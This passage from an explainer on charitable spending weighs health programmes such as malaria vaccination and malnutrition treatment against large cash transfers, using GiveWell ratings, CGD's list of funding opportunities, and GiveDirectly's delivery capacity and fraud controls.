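The comparison depends heavily on how much saving a life is worth relative to raising incomes. GiveWell normally values saving a life about 100 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. When it assesses programmes that raise incomes, it uses about 50, according to GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026). Switching to the lower figure would halve the rating of a programme whose only benefit is saving lives. A programme rated at eight would fall to four, the same as cash, while one rated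 at 16 would still do about twice as much good as cash. GiveWell calls all of its estimates extremely rough, but its better grants beat cash by enough to allow for a good deal of error.

The usual argument against spending tens of billions of dollars on health programmes is that they can't absorb that much. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025. Its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) projects that grants will approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026 and could reach several times that later. A $12 billion budget is about 12 times the 2026 projection. In early 2026, GiveWell lowered its funding threshold from eight times its benchmark to six because it expected more money, but it estimates that this will add only about $90 million in grants that year.

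The small number may say more about GiveWell than about health. GiveWell has only 79 researchers, twice as many as two years earlier, and it can't fund a programme that nobody has assessed. CGD lists several large opportunities:

- The vaccine alliance Gavi could use $4 billion to $5 billion to expand malaria vaccination by 2030.
- Small incentives for parents to complete their children's vaccinations in India, Indonesia and Tanzania could cost up to $600 million a year.
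- The International Rescue Committee could treat 10 million severely malnourished children a year, up from 600,000, for $450 million.

Together these come to about $2 billion a year. CGD says the list is incomplete and thinks Gavi, World Bank trust funds and competitive grants could together absorb tens of billions a year, including money for cash transfers and education. *What if the third wave is a puddle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that although individual organisations struggle to grow, global health and development as a whole has many programmes that could use more money well.

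The reply therefore fails for small budgets. With $1 billion a year, health programmes like these could use all of the money and, by GiveWell's measure, do more good than cash. With $12 billion, donors could fund every programme on CGD's health list and still have about $10 billion left. They would probably find more health programmes that beat cash, but each new one would tend to be harder to run or less effective than the last. With $33 billion a year, they could hardly avoid funding some things that do no better than cash. GiveWell's threshold would have to fall to three or four for cash to qualify, and it has already fallen by a quarter this year.

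The rating of cash could also rise. GiveWell gave GiveDirectly $4.6 million to test three variations, which it estimates would do four to six times as much good as the benchmark. The most promising one combines household payments with grants of $500 or $1,000 to local businesses in Malawi, so that shops can stock up before their customers have more to spend. GiveDirectly estimates that this version would do eight times as much good as the benchmark. GiveWell sees a 57 percent chance that it will fund this version further. Researchers are testing it in a randomized trial, but the other two pilots have no random comparison group and will mainly show whether the programme is workable.

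Health programmes also need steadier funding than lump-sum cash programmes. Families need new mosquito nets every few years and malaria medicine every rainy season, so a sudden funding cut leaves children unprotected. A lump-sum transfer is complete once the family receives it. A donor with both reliable and unreliable funding could use the reliable part for health and the rest for lump sums.

### How fast anyone could deliver the cash

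GiveDirectly is the obvious organisation to deliver large lump sums, but the amounts it has sent so far are small compared with these budgets. It has sent more than $900 million to over 1.7 million people since 2009, according to J-PAL's *Giving directly to support poor households*. A $12 billion programme would have to send more than ten times that total every year.

GiveDirectly (2024) expected to deliver about $84 million in Africa that year and said its existing team could have delivered $140 million, so money was the limit. It now aims to be able to deliver $5 billion a year by 2028, about 50 times the roughly $100 million it spent in 2024. CGD's *How to Spend Your AI Philanthropy on Education* is less optimistic, reporting that GiveDirectly thinks it could only double its spending in a year, or perhaps grow tenfold with hard work. If its spending doubled every year from 2024, it would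 reach $1.6 billion in 2028 and pass $12 billion only in 2031.

Most of the work is in the villages. Field officers hold a meeting to explain the programme, then go door to door to check the list of residents from local leaders. They register each household, help people who lack an identity card or a mobile money account, and offer a phone to anyone without one. After the payments, staff call every recipient to check that the money arrived. If one person can make 40 calls a day, calling 10 million households a year would take about 1,100 people.

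Recipients also need somewhere to withdraw the money as cash. GiveWell cites GiveDirectly's estimates of 472,000 mobile money agents in Uganda and 24,000 in Mozambique. If every extremely poor household in Uganda received $1,000 within a year and withdrew it all, each agent would hand out an average of $24 a day. In Mozambique, the average would be about $650 a day, more cash than many small shopkeepers could keep. A Mozambican programme would have to spread its payments over several years or recruit more agents first.

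Governments can move far larger sums. India spends roughly $210 billion a year on social protection. Sahoo and colleagues cite one-off registration costs of $1 to $3 per household for national registers, and payment fees of about 1 to 3 percent. These figures leave out much of what a charity pays for, such as village meetings and follow-up calls. Even if a government system cut the delivery cost of a $1,000 payment from $200 to $50, a $12 billion budget would reach only 11.4 million households instead of 10 million. Speed is the greater advantage, because a government with a working register and payment system doesn't need to build them village by village. Countries without them would need to invest in identity and payment systems before they could distribute large sums.

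Fraud becomes a larger risk when a programme grows quickly. In 2022, GiveDirectly lost about $900,000 to a fraud in the Democratic Republic of Congo that involved some of its own staff. A programme that spends $12 billion a year would lose $120 million a year if 1 percent went to fraud, more than GiveDirectly spent on all its international programmes in 2024.

If a programme pays only poor households, families have a reason to hide what they own and officials can sell places on the list. Paying everyone in a village removes that incentive, but people may still invent residents, split one household into two or move in for the registration. In Malawi, GiveDirectly pays each adult separately, so families gain nothing by splitting a household. Door-to-door checks catch some invented residents. Calls to recipients can reveal missing payments, but only if the real recipient answers, so the staff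 who register a family shouldn't also control its phone account or make the follow-up call.

These checks take time, and a donor in a hurry will be tempted to skip them. A programme that starts at $1 billion a year and grows as it passes its audits would reach fewer families in the first few years, but it would leave time to learn whether the first payments had raised prices or strengthened the currency before larger ones began.
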